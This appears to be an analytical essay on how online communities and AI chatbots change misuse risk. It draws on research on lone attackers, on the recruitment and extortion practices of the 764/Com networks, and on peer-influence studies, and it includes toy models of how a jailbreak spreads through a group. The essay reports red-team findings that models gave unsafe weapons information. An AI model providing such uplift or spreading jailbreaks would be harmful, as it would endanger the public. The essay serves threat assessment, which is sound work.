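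Of the cases here, the Evergreen attacker came closest to having a supportive audience, because people expressed approval before the attack. It is less clear whether they knew of a plan or thought it was a pose. Both attackers killed themselves, so no trial will settle how much the encouragement mattered, and most of the evidence is what researchers have pieced together from online accounts. Neither case shows that the community helped with preparation. In a threat model, this kind of community matters mainly by affecting how many people attempt attacks.

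Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", is the standard example of a truly isolated attacker. He carried out 16 bombings over 17 years, killing three people and injuring 23, and had no known helpers or circle of sympathizers. Hamm and Spaaij nevertheless include him among those who broadcast their intent, which shows that an attacker can do so without having a sympathetic audience. Schuurman and colleagues regard him and Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, as exceptions.

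But the few lone attackers without an audience can do much of the damage. Schuurman and colleagues found that attackers who paid more attention to secrecy tended to be more lethal. The 38 attackers from before 2001 in Hamm and Spaaij's data committed 171 attacks, and three of them, including Kaczynski, committed about 49 of those. Even if nine in ten lone attackers had an audience, the rest could do more than a tenth of the harm, particularly with weapons for which patience is an advantage.

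### When the companion is a chatbot

Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the figure of 53% for social isolation. If so many lone attackers are isolated, AI can now serve as their partner and mentor. Manuals and scientific papers have always circulated, but a capable model may be able to explain why an attempt went wrong, as an experienced colleague could and a manual can't. On this view, testers are right to imitate a lone person, because AI makes the most difference to someone working alone.

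Klempner works at Alice, an AI safety company that tested several leading models in February 2026. Its testers played a lone person interested in biological weapons or explosives, and experts with doctorates reviewed the answers. In some conversations, models gave information that the experts judged highly unsafe and practical enough to act on. This is good evidence that a person without accomplices could get dangerous advice. It doesn't show that the advice would have been enough for an attack, since nobody tried to carry it out and the testers were professionals. Alice also didn't compare the models with human companions, so the claim that AI can replace them is an inference.

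Klempner also argues that AI keeps people from giving up. According to his rule of thumb, half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort doubles. That makes the number who persist inversely proportional to the effort:

share who persist = original effort ÷ new effort

If setbacks quadruple the effort, a quarter of the would-be attackers remain. If a chatbot then halves the effort, half of the original group remain. He offers no measurements to support the rule, but it applies equally well to the community argument, because a human adviser who halves the effort has the same effect. If a chatbot and an adviser each halve the effort independently, four times as many people persist as with neither, but if they give the same advice, the second adds nothing. Whether AI replaces peers or adds to them depends on which of these cases is closer to the truth, and the rule can't be used to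 determine that.

An attacker mentored by a chatbot might also leave fewer warnings, although Klempner doesn't make this argument. Police can intercept messages between an attacker and a human helper, but they would lose that opportunity if software replaced the helper. But attackers also tell people about their convictions and anger, and most leakage is not a request for help. Hamm and Spaaij found that attackers seek recognition even while withdrawing from society, and a chatbot can praise a plan but can't make anyone famous among admirers of mass killers. Conversations with a chatbot may also leave a record, which would serve as a warning only if the company noticed it in time and told someone. Bartkus's conversations left one, but investigators cited it only after the bombing.

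The main studies of lone attackers end between 2012 and 2015, well before anybody could confide in a capable chatbot. Hamm and Spaaij found that the share of attackers who broadcast their intent fell from 84% (32 of 38) before 2001 to 76% (34 of 45) afterwards, but the difference is too small to establish a trend. If chatbots are replacing human confidants, a similar count of attackers since 2023 should show a clearer fall. ISD's 16 disrupted plots suggest that True Crime Community members still often give themselves away. But somebody who had left such communities for a chatbot would probably not appear in ISD's count.

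## How online communities recruit, reward and escalate offenders

The community argument's third claim is that communities that approve of offending often lead their members to commit more offences, or worse ones, than the same people would have committed elsewhere. The Com is a good place to look for this effect because some of its groups tell recruits outright which crimes will get them in. The effect is hard to measure there, however, because outsiders usually learn who the members were only after the police have arrested them.

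### How the groups work

Members of the Com move between cybercrime, extortion and offline violence. They also trade services. For example, a hacker may find a victim's personal details for an extortionist.

Bradley Cadenhead, a 15-year-old in Texas, founded 764 on the chat platform Discord in 2020 and named it after his postcode. He said he had between 200 and 400 followers. In 2023 he pleaded guilty to nine offences involving child sexual abuse material and was sentenced to up to 80 years. The group survived the loss of its founder. According to ABC News' *Leader of extremist '764' network pleads guilty to sexually exploiting children* (2026), Prasan Nepal led it for nearly four years. He pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to conspiring to sexually exploit minors and faces 15 to 30 years in prison, with sentencing expected in May 2027. Another member received 77 years in August 2026, a record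 according to CBS News' *Member of online extremist network "764" gets record 77 years in prison*.

Recruiters usually first contact children and teenagers in ordinary places, such as the games Roblox and Minecraft and online groups for people with eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. Perpetrators often seek out people who are vulnerable and easy to manipulate, according to AFP's (2026) report on Swedish prosecutors charging an alleged perpetrator. A recruiter may pretend to be in love with the target and send gifts until the target shares an intimate picture or a secret. The recruiter then threatens to publish it unless the target does something worse on camera. Each new recording gives the recruiter more to threaten with, so the demands can keep growing against the target's will.

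People who want to join a private group have to commit a crime and record it. A group might accept several acts of vandalism, a smaller number of extortions, or a single stabbing. The recording proves that the recruit is willing to offend, and the group can use it as publicity. The other members can also use it to blackmail the recruit, which makes leaving dangerous. Someone who joined out of curiosity could therefore be too afraid to leave.

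Existing members compete for status. David Scott, then head of the FBI's counterterrorism division, told ABC News that more extreme violence "raises their stature within the groups" (ABC News' *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'* (2025)). Jairo Tinajero, an Arkansas man who had plotted to murder a 14-year-old girl, said when he pleaded guilty that he believed the murder would improve his standing in 764. His statement is unusually direct evidence of a status motive, but the girl had started to resist his demands, so he may have had other reasons to want her dead.

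Competition for status can push a whole group towards worse offences. Suppose ten members have each posted a video of vandalism. An eleventh video earns little attention, so the next person who wants to stand out has to commit a more serious offence, and other members then have to match it. The group escalates even if nobody wants to be more than one step ahead of the rest. Some people may also join in only once enough others have, as in threshold models of collective behaviour. Members often treat the risk of arrest as a source of status, so the threat of punishment may deter them less than it would an isolated offender, or even add to the reward.

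Members play four main roles, though one person can play several at once and move between them.

| Role | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Founds a group, sets its rules and directs offences | Cadenhead |
| Propagandist | Makes videos and images that promote the group and incite others | Cameron Finnigan, a British teenager who urged members to attack homeless people |
| Extorter | Grooms victims and blackmails them | Finnigan again, who called himself a "high-level extorter" |
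| Directed follower | Commits offences that other members demand, often while still a child | Two 14-year-old Swedish boys who stabbed strangers |

Victims can become offenders. In Vernon, Connecticut, police arrested a teenage girl, a former honour-roll student, for conspiring with a 764 follower overseas to direct bomb threats at her own community. They also found sexual images of her on her devices, which suggests that somebody had exploited her. A threat model that sorts people into attackers and victims would fit this case poorly, because the same process may have made her both.

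### What the arrests can and can't show

Researchers who searched court records, press releases and other public information counted 295 arrests linked to the Com in 33 countries between February 2020 and May 2026. They attributed 5,375 victims to the people arrested, including at least 22 deaths. The victim total includes both "individuals and entities", among them 143 animals and 76 damaged properties.

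The largest category is the 1,754 victims of swatting, which means making a false emergency call to send armed police to somebody's door. Another 1,747 were victims of sadistic extortion, and 1,633 were victims of cybercrime. Because swatting and cybercrime account for 63% of the total, the total is a poor measure of the abuse for which 764 is best known. The average is about 18 victims per person arrested, but a single prolific caller or hacker can add many victims, so the typical number may be much lower.

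The median age at arrest was 19 among the 229 people whose age the researchers could establish. Of the offenders whose gender they knew, 95% were male. Most offenders had been active in the Com for years before their arrest, so many probably began as minors. The median age of victims was 13, but the researchers could find ages for only 251 of them.

Many cases are missing from the count because courts often seal records that involve minors, some countries don't publish court records, and officials don't always identify a case as linked to the Com. Laws also differ between countries. Canada has listed 764 as a terrorist entity, whereas US prosecutors had no similar designation to rely on and so had fewer charges available, according to *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025), a report by the American counterterrorism research centre NCITE. The dataset counts some people only as offenders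 even though other members had abused or coerced them first.

Arrests also depend on how hard the police look. NCITE reports that the FBI had more than 250 investigations into the 764 network and similar groups in May 2025 and more than 350 by December. This increase of about 40% in seven months could reflect more crime, more reports from parents and platforms, or more agents working on such cases, and it doesn't measure how quickly members escalate.

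The main problem with the third claim is that the dataset includes only people the police arrested. It omits members who watched, talked and left without committing a serious offence. No reliable count of members seems to exist, and the 295 arrests would be about one in ten members if the Com had 3,000 but about one in a hundred if it had 30,000. Even if researchers knew the arrest rate, they would have to compare it with the rate among similar young people who never joined.

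Not everyone in the dataset offended for status. Some people, especially those involved mainly in cybercrime, were on the edge of this culture and may have had more practical aims, such as money. The arrests show that the Com contains many young offenders who have done a great deal of harm, but not how many of them became offenders because of the Com.

### Two stabbings in Sweden

On January 4, 2025, a 14-year-old boy in the Swedish city of Borås stabbed a 55-year-old woman who was walking her dog and broadcast the attack to an online audience. She survived life-threatening injuries. Chat records show that members of the group had judged beforehand that slashing tyres was not enough to earn him membership and had told him to find a human target. He told police that people he had met online had pressured him and that viewers had urged him on during the broadcast. He also said he had wanted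 to belong.

This is about as close as a single case can come to showing influence, because it allows a comparison between the crime the boy would have settled for and the one the group required. Selection can explain why a boy willing to damage property for admission was in that chat group, but not why the target changed from a car to a person after the members rejected the lesser crime. If the group had accepted damage to the tyres, he might have stopped there, at least for a while.

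Some doubt remains. Investigators found material about mass murderers on his devices, so he may already have been considering violence and might have attacked somebody later without any demand. He also had a reason to blame others once the police had caught him, but the chat records support the central part of his account independently of what he said afterwards.

Despite the group's approval, members later claimed that they had reported the boy to the police for fun. In May 2025 a district court found that he had carried out the stabbing but did not classify it as attempted murder, and an appeal court upheld that finding in July. Swedish criminal law doesn't punish children under 15, so the proceedings only established what he had done.

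Another 14-year-old stabbed an elderly man in Hässelby, a suburb of Stockholm, on September 13, 2024. The boy had spent two or three years in the online group and described it as one of the few places where he felt he belonged. He said a user called "Chai", also a teenager, had blackmailed him into the attack. Chai had also reassured him that someone so young would face almost no consequences. In April 2025, a court found that the boy had committed attempted murder.

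Swedish prosecutors charged Chai, by then 18, with 77 offences in May 2026. They called it a pilot case because it would test whether a person can commit violent crimes, not just sexual ones, over the internet. In September the district court in Umeå ruled that a person can, and sentenced him to more than ten years in prison (Karpmyr, 2026, *Ung man döms till fängelse för grova brott över internet*). The court held that someone who directs violence from a distance can be the real perpetrator even if another person carries it out. It called the sentence very high for someone who was between 15 and 17 at the time of the crimes.

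Chai denied the charges. He said he had been in a relationship with one victim, a girl in Australia, and that his contact with another, a man in Germany, had been sexual role play. The court rejected the role-play explanation and found that he had intended the man to die, so it convicted him on two counts of attempted murder. It acquitted him on several other charges, including three of incitement to suicide. For the attacks in Hässelby, it convicted him of aiding one attempted murder and of one aggravated assault.

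These verdicts are good evidence that one member influenced what others did. They don't settle the third claim, about how much violence the community added overall, because a court decides who is responsible for a particular crime, not how many crimes would have happened anyway. Chai might have found another boy to carry out the attack, or the boy might have found another instigator.

Both boys attacked with no accomplice present, so a witness would take each for a lone attacker. But they would rank as much less independent on Borum, Fein and Vossekuil's scale of "direction" than an attacker who had chosen his own target.

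### Separating selection from influence

Suppose a survey finds that teenagers with delinquent friends are three times as likely to offend as other teenagers. The friends' influence could explain the whole difference, but so could selection, in which teenagers already inclined to offend choose delinquent friends. Criminologists have argued for decades about how much each contributes, and most of their evidence comes from schoolchildren and minor offences.

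The main argument that associates influence offenders comes from social learning theory, which holds that people learn to offend much as they learn anything else: they spend time with offenders, adopt attitudes that excuse crime, imitate what they see and repeat what brings rewards. A 2010 meta-analysis by Pratt, Cullen and colleagues found fairly strong links between offending and both delinquent associates and attitudes that favour crime. The links with imitation and reward were weaker.

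This only partly supports the community argument. Both selection and influence would produce the strong link with delinquent associates, and the argument's proposed cause, the status reward, belongs to the part of the theory with weaker support. That support may be weaker partly because the rewards are harder to measure. A teenager can easily tell a researcher whether his friends steal, but he may not remember, or even notice, how often they laughed when he stole something.

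Longitudinal network studies try to separate the explanations by looking at what changes first. Researchers repeatedly ask a school's pupils who their friends are and which offences they have committed. If Adam starts shoplifting after he befriends Ben, who already shoplifts, that suggests influence. If Adam already shoplifts and then befriends Ben, that suggests selection. A statistical model estimates both tendencies at once and can allow for other reasons people become friends, such as having a friend in common.

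A meta-analysis of such studies found support for both influence and selection. The average odds ratio was about 3.4 across 21 estimates of influence and about 1.4 across 28 estimates of selection, where 1 would mean no effect. For example, if an event has a 10% chance of happening, multiplying its odds by 3.4 raises the chance to about 27%, while multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to about 13%. Each average drew on about 21,000 participants.

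One ratio describes changes in behaviour and the other describes the choice of friends, so the larger ratio doesn't prove that influence accounts for more of the resemblance between friends. The strength of influence also varied with the country, the type of behaviour and when the researchers began collecting data. An average from schools therefore can't be applied to a chat group that demands a stabbing.

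*A meta-analysis of longitudinal peer influence effects in childhood and adolescence* (Giletta, Choukas-Bradley and colleagues, 2021) combined studies of a much wider range of behaviour and also found that peers influenced one another, but the average effect was small. Small effects can add up if they are repeated over months, but they can also fade, and two or three surveys a year may be too few to show which happened.

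Selection and influence can also reinforce each other. *Antisocial cognition as a mediator of the peer influence effect* found that young people who already behaved antisocially were more likely to develop attitudes that supported conflict with peers. Those attitudes may lead them to deviant friends, who may then encourage further offending. How much is attributed to selection therefore depends on how far back an observer looks. For example, a boy may choose to join a violent chat group, but an earlier, milder group may have shaped that choice.

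### When chance decides who the peers are

*How and when do peer deviant behaviours link to adolescent academic performance?* describes the American psychologist Thomas Dishion's work on "deviancy training", in which adolescents reward one another's rule-breaking with laughter and approval. The process needs no leader, blackmail or explicit instruction. One boy describes something he has done, the others laugh, and he has a reason to do it again or to tell a better story next time. Random assignment lets researchers separate this kind of influence from selection, because the participants don't choose their company.

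Some of the best evidence for this process comes from a programme called Adolescent Transitions, in which researchers randomly assigned some young people to group sessions that taught self-regulation. Their family interactions improved, but they also reported more smoking, and teachers reported more problem behaviour, both one year and three years later, according to *Substance Use Outcomes from Two Formats of a Cognitive-Behavioral Intervention*. The researchers found that deviancy training during unstructured moments in the sessions predicted these increases.

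Time in an online chat group is almost entirely unstructured. No adult leads the group, the conversation can go on all night, and members can reward one another at any time. This suggests that the effect could be much stronger in the Com than in a supervised programme. However, most people who can be talked into smoking or getting into trouble at school could probably never be talked into serious violence.

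Bringing aggressive children together doesn't always make them worse. A team led by John Lochman randomly assigned aggressive children to group or individual versions of another programme, Coping Power. Both versions reduced problem behaviour, although teachers saw more improvement in the children given individual sessions. What happens in a group therefore seems to matter at least as much as who is in it. A group that teaches self-control under adult supervision may do some good despite its members' influence on one another, but a group that admits people for committing crimes has nothing similar to offset that influence.

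Researchers can't ethically assign people at random to groups that encourage serious crime, so laboratory experiments study much smaller temptations. In *An experimental investigation of the influence of deviant peers on own deviancy*, Mercer, Crocetti and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of a brief meeting with a deviant peer by giving 69 university students the chance to cheat for part of a reward of up to ten euros. Even a large effect in such an experiment would be weak evidence about somebody who spends two years in 764.

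Server closures might offer a better test of whether members influence one another. When a platform closes a violent chat server, the server's members lose contact with some of their peers for reasons that have little to do with their own plans. If they then offended less than members of similar servers that stayed open, influence would be the more likely explanation. Researchers would need to follow members who moved to another platform, and they would need data that platforms and the police rarely share.

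### Whether online peers count

Most research on peers concerns friends who meet in person, so it may not apply to people who know each other only by a username. In a survey of 1,177 pupils in six school districts, pupils whose online peers encouraged delinquency were generally already getting that encouragement elsewhere. Online peers may therefore add little to what an ordinary teenager hears from friends at school.

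That finding may not hold for the small minority who join the Com. The Hässelby attacker described his online group as one of his only experiences of belonging, which suggests that he had few offline friends whose views the group could repeat. Such people would be rare in a survey of 1,177 pupils, so even a very strong effect on them would hardly change the average. In *Online Peers and Delinquency* (2024), Gallupe, Weulen Kranenbarg, Weerman and colleagues examined both offline and online peers, distinguished influence and selection from receptivity, and concluded that research on delinquent peers should include what happens online.

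In contrast with 764, communities of young hackers can influence beginners without blackmailing them. Holt found that hackers mostly worked alone but learned skills and norms from loose networks. Britain's National Crime Agency reached a similar conclusion in a 2017 study of how young people enter cybercrime. Many cared less about money than about completing a challenge and proving themselves to their peers. Some had started on forums about cheating in computer games before moving on to hacking forums.

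Hacking communities mainly admire skill. A beginner learns something from each attempt, and the people who praise him may also show him how to do better. These communities may therefore increase both the number of attempts and the chance that an attempt succeeds. A group like 764 demands less skill of its followers, since slashing tyres or stabbing a stranger takes very little, and it mainly affects what they are willing to do.

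Selection is also harder to rule out for hackers. A teenager who enjoys breaking into computers has an obvious reason to join a hacking forum, and he might have taught himself from manuals without one. Few teenagers with an eating disorder join a support group because they want to commit extortion. If members of 764 find them there and later persuade or force them to harm others, their reasons for joining the support group explain much less of their later offending.

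### Which members the groups change

Selection can fully explain a group's apparent effect only if the people it attracts would have committed similar offences without it. That may be true of Cadenhead. He said he had been looking at images of torture since he was ten. At 13, two years before he founded 764, he faced a juvenile charge for threatening to shoot up his school, and he later threatened to kill his father. 764 could not have caused what he did before it existed, although earlier online communities may have contributed.

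Even so, a community can increase the harm its leaders do without making them crueller. A violent boy in Texas would normally have had power over only a few people nearby, but 764 gave him followers who harmed themselves at his request. Chai lived in northern Sweden and had victims in Stockholm, Germany and Australia.

Recruiters of directed followers look for loneliness, mental illness and family trouble. These problems are common among teenagers, and very few teenagers who have them ever stab anyone, so selecting for them doesn't explain why a group's members become violent. Children who already behave badly may also drift towards such groups. According to *When Being Bad Feels Good*, a review of research on positive emotion and antisocial behaviour, well-behaved children are more likely to reject antisocial ones, who are then more likely to seek out deviant peers.

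Peers influence some vulnerable children more than others. *The Relative Roles of Peer and Parent Predictors in Minor Adolescent Delinquency* found that peer pressure was associated with more delinquency among boys in early adolescence who had poor relationships with their mothers. Deviant peers appeared to matter much less for boys who had better relationships with their mothers. The study covered minor offences, but its findings are consistent with how recruiters choose their targets. They also suggest one reason many people could spend time in a violent group without ever committing a serious crime.

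Some members fall between leaders and followers, and their cases are harder to judge. Finnigan was isolated, and other children had bullied him. The judge accepted that 764 had given him a sense of identity and purpose, but not that he had been an unwilling member. Ronndog Keefe, a young New Zealander with no previous criminal record, spent about two years in these networks. He pleaded guilty to 13 charges, including distributing child sexual abuse material and making threats to kill. He said that members of 764 had coerced him, but the court rejected this and sentenced him to five years and four months.

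Defendants have a motive to exaggerate the pressure on them, so these rejections are a reason to be cautious about similar claims in other cases. But the rejections don't show that the groups had no influence, because a court can find that a man acted willingly even if he would never have wanted to commit the crime without his peers' approval. Keefe had told a young woman that he wanted to carry out a mass attack to become notorious, and notoriety requires an audience. It is difficult to know whether he got that wish from the networks or only expressed it there.

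An online group can greatly increase the number of offenders even if its leaders would have offended without it. For example, a chat group might have five leaders who would all have offended anyway and 40 followers, of whom only one would have. If the five leaders and ten of the followers go on to offend, the group has 15 offenders instead of six. It has added nine, or 60% of the total, even though 30 followers never offend. An investigator would conclude that the group attracts offenders or that it creates them, depending on whether they studied only the leaders or only the followers.

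Research on adolescents provides fairly good evidence that peers influence minor offending. For serious violence, the evidence of peer influence comes from individual cases. It is strongest for isolated minors whom other community members threatened or told exactly what to do, moderate at best for willing members who seek status, and weak as an explanation of why leaders became violent. Nearly all of it concerns people in their teens or early twenties, so it is little help in predicting how a chat group would affect an older adult with scientific training and a settled plan.

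## How uplift changes when a tool spreads among peers

The fourth claim of the community argument is that a tool spread among peers changes risk in ways that a test on individuals misses. Estimates of this change can wrongly credit the tool with what the group would have done anyway. The account thief from the earlier example makes two attempts when he uses his chatbot alone and ten when he uses it in the group of 200. If he would have made eight attempts in the same group without a chatbot, the chatbot raised his attempts by only a quarter. A developer needs to know whether giving a tool to a group adds more or less harm than giving it to the same number of isolated people.

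Of the four factors in expected harm, a trial on individuals mainly measures the chance of success per attempt.

| Factor | What a trial on individuals can show | What could change when peers share the tool |
|---|---|---|
| People who try | Nothing, because researchers recruit the participants | Some members start only after seeing others succeed |
| Attempts per person | Usually nothing, because researchers set the task and the time | Praise and advice keep members going after a failure |
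| Success per attempt | The gain for somebody without helpers | One member's working method reaches the rest, or peers already supply what the tool offers |
| Harm per success | Little, because the target is fixed | Members compete to hit richer or more vulnerable victims |

### Counting attackers and attempts

In their study of cybercrime, Murray and colleagues combine the first two factors in a single ratio:

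volume uplift = (attackers with AI × attempts per attacker with AI) ÷ (attackers without AI × attempts per attacker without AI)

If AI raised the number of attackers from 100 to 150 and the attempts per attacker from two to three, the total number of attempts would rise from 200 to 450. Volume uplift would be 2.25 even if each attempt was no more likely to succeed.

The figures for attacks without AI come from police, industry and media sources, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. Murray and colleagues could not look up figures for attacks with AI, so they used two sets of hacking tests to ask for estimates of how many people would attack, and how often, if attackers had an AI system able to solve a test of a given difficulty. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, and revised them after a discussion.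 For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave estimates in the role of five different experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

The estimated number of attacks generally rose, most of all for phishing by amateurs and data theft by individuals or very small groups. With the AI of late 2025, the estimate for espionage by states fell, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average. The number of attempts per attacker was never the factor that changed total risk the most. The simulated experts reasoned that attacking more often would increase the risk of detection and require more infrastructure. The estimated number of ransomware attackers targeting small businesses rose, but the number targeting large ones hardly did.

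These numbers are among the least reliable in the study. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities. Communities would have their largest effect on the number of attacks, which experts find hardest to estimate.

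The calculation doesn't explicitly include peers. The historical data reflect whatever help criminals already gave one another, but the change in the number of attackers depends only on how capable the AI is. If an expert pictured beginners copying a successful friend, readers couldn't tell from the final number. Murray and colleagues mention that higher success rates might attract more attackers, but they don't model this feedback. They also acknowledge difficulty modeling criminals who carry out only part of an attack. For example, one scenario follows people who steal passwords and sell them, so it needs a rough assumption about what the buyers do next.

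Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, hold the number of attempts fixed. They show how a developer might argue that its safeguards keep the risk acceptably low. Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000, whom they also call a "lone wolf", and an attempt means more than two weeks of work. In their model,

expected yearly harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

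where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long novices keep going, and p(t) is the chance of success for a novice who puts in time t. AI affects only p(t), by saving time, and safeguards cost the novice some of that time again.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but they argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. This is reasonable for the number of attempts, a. Harm is proportional to a, so a developer who fears that a community might double the number of attempts can double a. But the developer would need some idea of the right multiple, which a trial on individuals can't provide.

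More attacks also don't have to cause more harm if defences improve. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) calculates that a small, steady increase in the number of defences can offset an exponential rise in the number of attacks. For example, if an attack has a 10% chance of getting past each layer of defence, one more layer cancels out a tenfold rise in attacks, and six more cancel out a millionfold rise. This works only if getting past one layer doesn't help with the next and the chance stays at 10%. Both conditions are less likely to hold when attackers tell one another how they got through.

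### Toy example: sharing a working method

The numbers in this toy example and the three after it are invented. Suppose each of 200 people has a 2% chance of finding a way to make a chatbot help with a crime. If they are isolated, about four of them will end up with a working method. If they belong to one group and any find reaches everyone, either all 200 have the method or nobody does. The chance that all of them have it is

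1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

If 200 people each have an independent 2% chance of getting past a model's safeguards, and anyone who succeeds shares the method with the rest, about 196 people will have the method on average, compared with four if nobody shared. A trial that tested the 200 people separately would correctly find that about 2% got past the safeguards, which might reassure a developer even though the group would almost certainly get past them.

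The example assumes that everybody searches, that whoever finds a method shares it, and that it works for anyone who copies it. If only 20 members search and the rest rely on them, the chance that someone finds and shares a method drops to 33%. It also drops to about 33% if all 200 search but a finder shares the method only one time in ten. In both cases, the average number of people with a working method is still at least 66, far more than four.

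The example also assumes that members search independently, although people in the same group probably try many of the same tricks. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no member could find a method to get past the safeguards, and that otherwise each member has a 4% chance of finding one. Isolated people would still find four methods on average, but the group would have only about a 50% chance of finding any.

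A jailbreak shared among peers may not work for long. In the scheme that Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer updates its models every 24 hours using jailbreaks that people have reported or posted online. Any member of the group could report the jailbreak, so sharing it may give more people access for a shorter time.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate a worst case in which a jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level because novices needed time to make use of the help, which would give the developer time to react. But they assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people attempt misuse. If a group celebrated the jailbreak and dared its members to use it, the developer might have much less than three months.

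### Toy example: joining in

A method that reaches 200 people does no harm until somebody uses it. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each member of a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. If a crowd of 100 has thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 acts first, the person with a threshold of 1 joins next, and each new participant brings in another until all 100 are taking part.

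Now suppose the thresholds in a chat group of 100 are 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 99. One member steals an account, but the other 99 each need to see at least two others do it first, so nobody follows. Then the group gets a chatbot that makes theft a little easier, and each of the 99 needs one fewer example before trying. The thresholds are now 0, 1, 1, 2 and so on up to 98. Two people follow the first thief, then a fourth joins them, and eventually all 100 take part. A trial would show that the chatbot made theft slightly easier for each person, but not that the number of thieves had risen from one to 100.

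The example is contrived, because the group was one person short of a chain reaction. In most groups, lowering every threshold by one would add a few people or nobody. But Granovetter found similar tipping points with less artificial numbers. When he gave 100 people thresholds on a bell curve with an average of 25, about six of them acted as long as the spread was fairly narrow, but nearly all of them did once the standard deviation passed about 12.2.

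Chance also affects whether offending spreads. If 100 people come together at random from a large population in which every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common, there is a 37% chance that nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody starts, and a further 14% chance that one person starts and nobody follows. More than half of such crowds therefore produce at most one offender, even though a crowd that matched the population exactly would produce 100. Chance can also work in the other direction, which is a concern for anyone assessing online communities. With enough chat groups, offending could spread through a few even if it never would in the typical group.

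The simple model also assumes that everyone sees everyone else and gives them equal weight. When Granovetter's team let friends count for more than strangers, the chain reaction in the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 usually broke down, and the most common result was a single rioter. Online, members see only what others choose to post, so a faked screenshot of a payment could count as much as a real theft. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to the exact mix of thresholds. Someone who acts on impulse can fill a gap in the thresholds that would otherwise have stopped the chain.

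There is some evidence that people have such thresholds for minor crimes. McGloin, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Can the group disincentivize offending?*, surveyed 1,966 students at three universities. In one scenario, concert organisers cut a show short without refunds, and somebody suggested taking food and drinks from their stands. Only 4.2% of students said they would steal if nobody else did, but another 43.4% would do so once enough others had started. A survey that asked only whether students would steal if nobody else did would have missed about nine in ten of the potential thieves. In an earlier study by McGloin and Rowan, 40% of students said they would steal or damage property only if others began.

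Larger groups can also deter people. When McGloin and colleagues asked students about joining a fight against a stranger, 18% would have fought alone. The share willing to fight rose to 21% when a few of the ten people present were already fighting, then fell to about 12% when most of them were. Of the students who were willing to fight at some point, 68% said they would stop if enough others joined in, compared with 28% of the would-be thieves. Criminals who share a tool might have similar limits, since 100 people running the same scam could make victims wary.

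The students were answering questions about hypothetical snack thefts and scuffles in which they could see the crowd around them. Their answers make it plausible that some people offend only after others do, but don't show how many would join in extortion. About half of the students said they would not steal even if all 100 people did, and that share would presumably be much higher for a serious crime.

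### Giving up and trying again

With a chatbot, each of the account thief's attempts has a 6% chance of success, so two attempts give him a 12% chance of at least one success and ten give him 46%. Without the chatbot, each attempt has a 2% chance, and two give him only 4%. Going from two attempts to ten therefore helps him more than the chatbot does. This assumes that his chances stay the same each time. They would improve if he or his friends worked out what had gone wrong, and get worse if he kept repeating the same mistake.

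Encouragement can also change how much AI raises the success rate. Suppose that, in the model by Clymer and colleagues, half of novices quit after three weeks and half after twelve. Without AI, those who quit early never succeed and the others succeed 4% of the time, for an average of 2%. With AI, the figures are 2% and 10%, for an average of 6%, so AI adds four percentage points. If a group persuades everyone to continue for twelve weeks, the average rises to 4% without AI and 10% with it. AI then adds six points, although neither the AI nor the novices' ability has changed.

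A chatbot can also keep a discouraged novice going, as Klempner argues. Trials may exaggerate how long people persist, because participants recruited for a set period have a reason to keep working when they get stuck, while a novice at home can stop. A trial could therefore overstate the danger from isolated people who would have given up in the first week.

### Toy example: replacing peers' help or adding to it

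Suppose AI raises an isolated novice's chance of success from 1% to 5%, a gain of four percentage points. Suppose also that a novice with expert peers has an 8% chance without AI. If AI mostly replaces the help those peers already provide, it might raise his chance to 10%, a gain of two points. If AI adds to their help, his chance might rise to 30%, a gain of 22 points.

A two-step crime shows how such different results could arise. Alone, the novice has a 10% chance of completing each step, so he succeeds 1% of the time. AI raises his chance at the first step to 50%, and his overall chance to 5%. If his peers help with the same step and raise it to 80%, he succeeds 8% of the time. Even a perfect chatbot for that step could then raise his overall chance only to 10%, because he still has only a 10% chance at the second. But if his peers raise the second step to 80% instead, adding AI's help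 with the first gives him a 40% chance overall (50% × 80%). The example's 30% allows for some overlap between the two kinds of help.

As with the account thief, uplift ratios can mislead here. The isolated novice's ratio is 5, while the connected novice's ratio is only 3.75, even in the case where AI adds 22 points.

The peers may not be experts. Many members of a boastful group know less than they claim, and a beginner may not be able to tell. AI could help him check their advice, or they could catch its errors, and in either case he would gain more from using both than from using one alone. AI could also weaken the group. Members who get their answers from a chatbot have less reason to ask one another, and those who answered questions for admiration may lose interest.

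### Dividing the work

Groups can also split a job so that nobody has to learn all of it. A person who gets each of five steps right 80% of the time completes the job 33% of the time. Five specialists who are each right 95% of the time complete it 77% of the time. But they have to hand the work over four times, and if one handover in 20 goes wrong, their success rate falls to 63%.

AI can be especially valuable to a group that lacks one specialist. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a group has four members who are each 95% reliable at one step but nobody who gets the fifth right more than 10% of the time. The group succeeds in about 8% of attempts. If AI raises the weak step to 50%, it succeeds in about 41%. A loner who is only 10% reliable at every step gets the same fivefold uplift if AI raises one of them to 50%, but his chance of success goes from one in 100,000 to one in 20,000.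 At least while AI can do only one of the steps, it adds more danger in the hands of this group than in the loner's, contrary to the usual assumption that AI is most dangerous in the hands of someone with no help.

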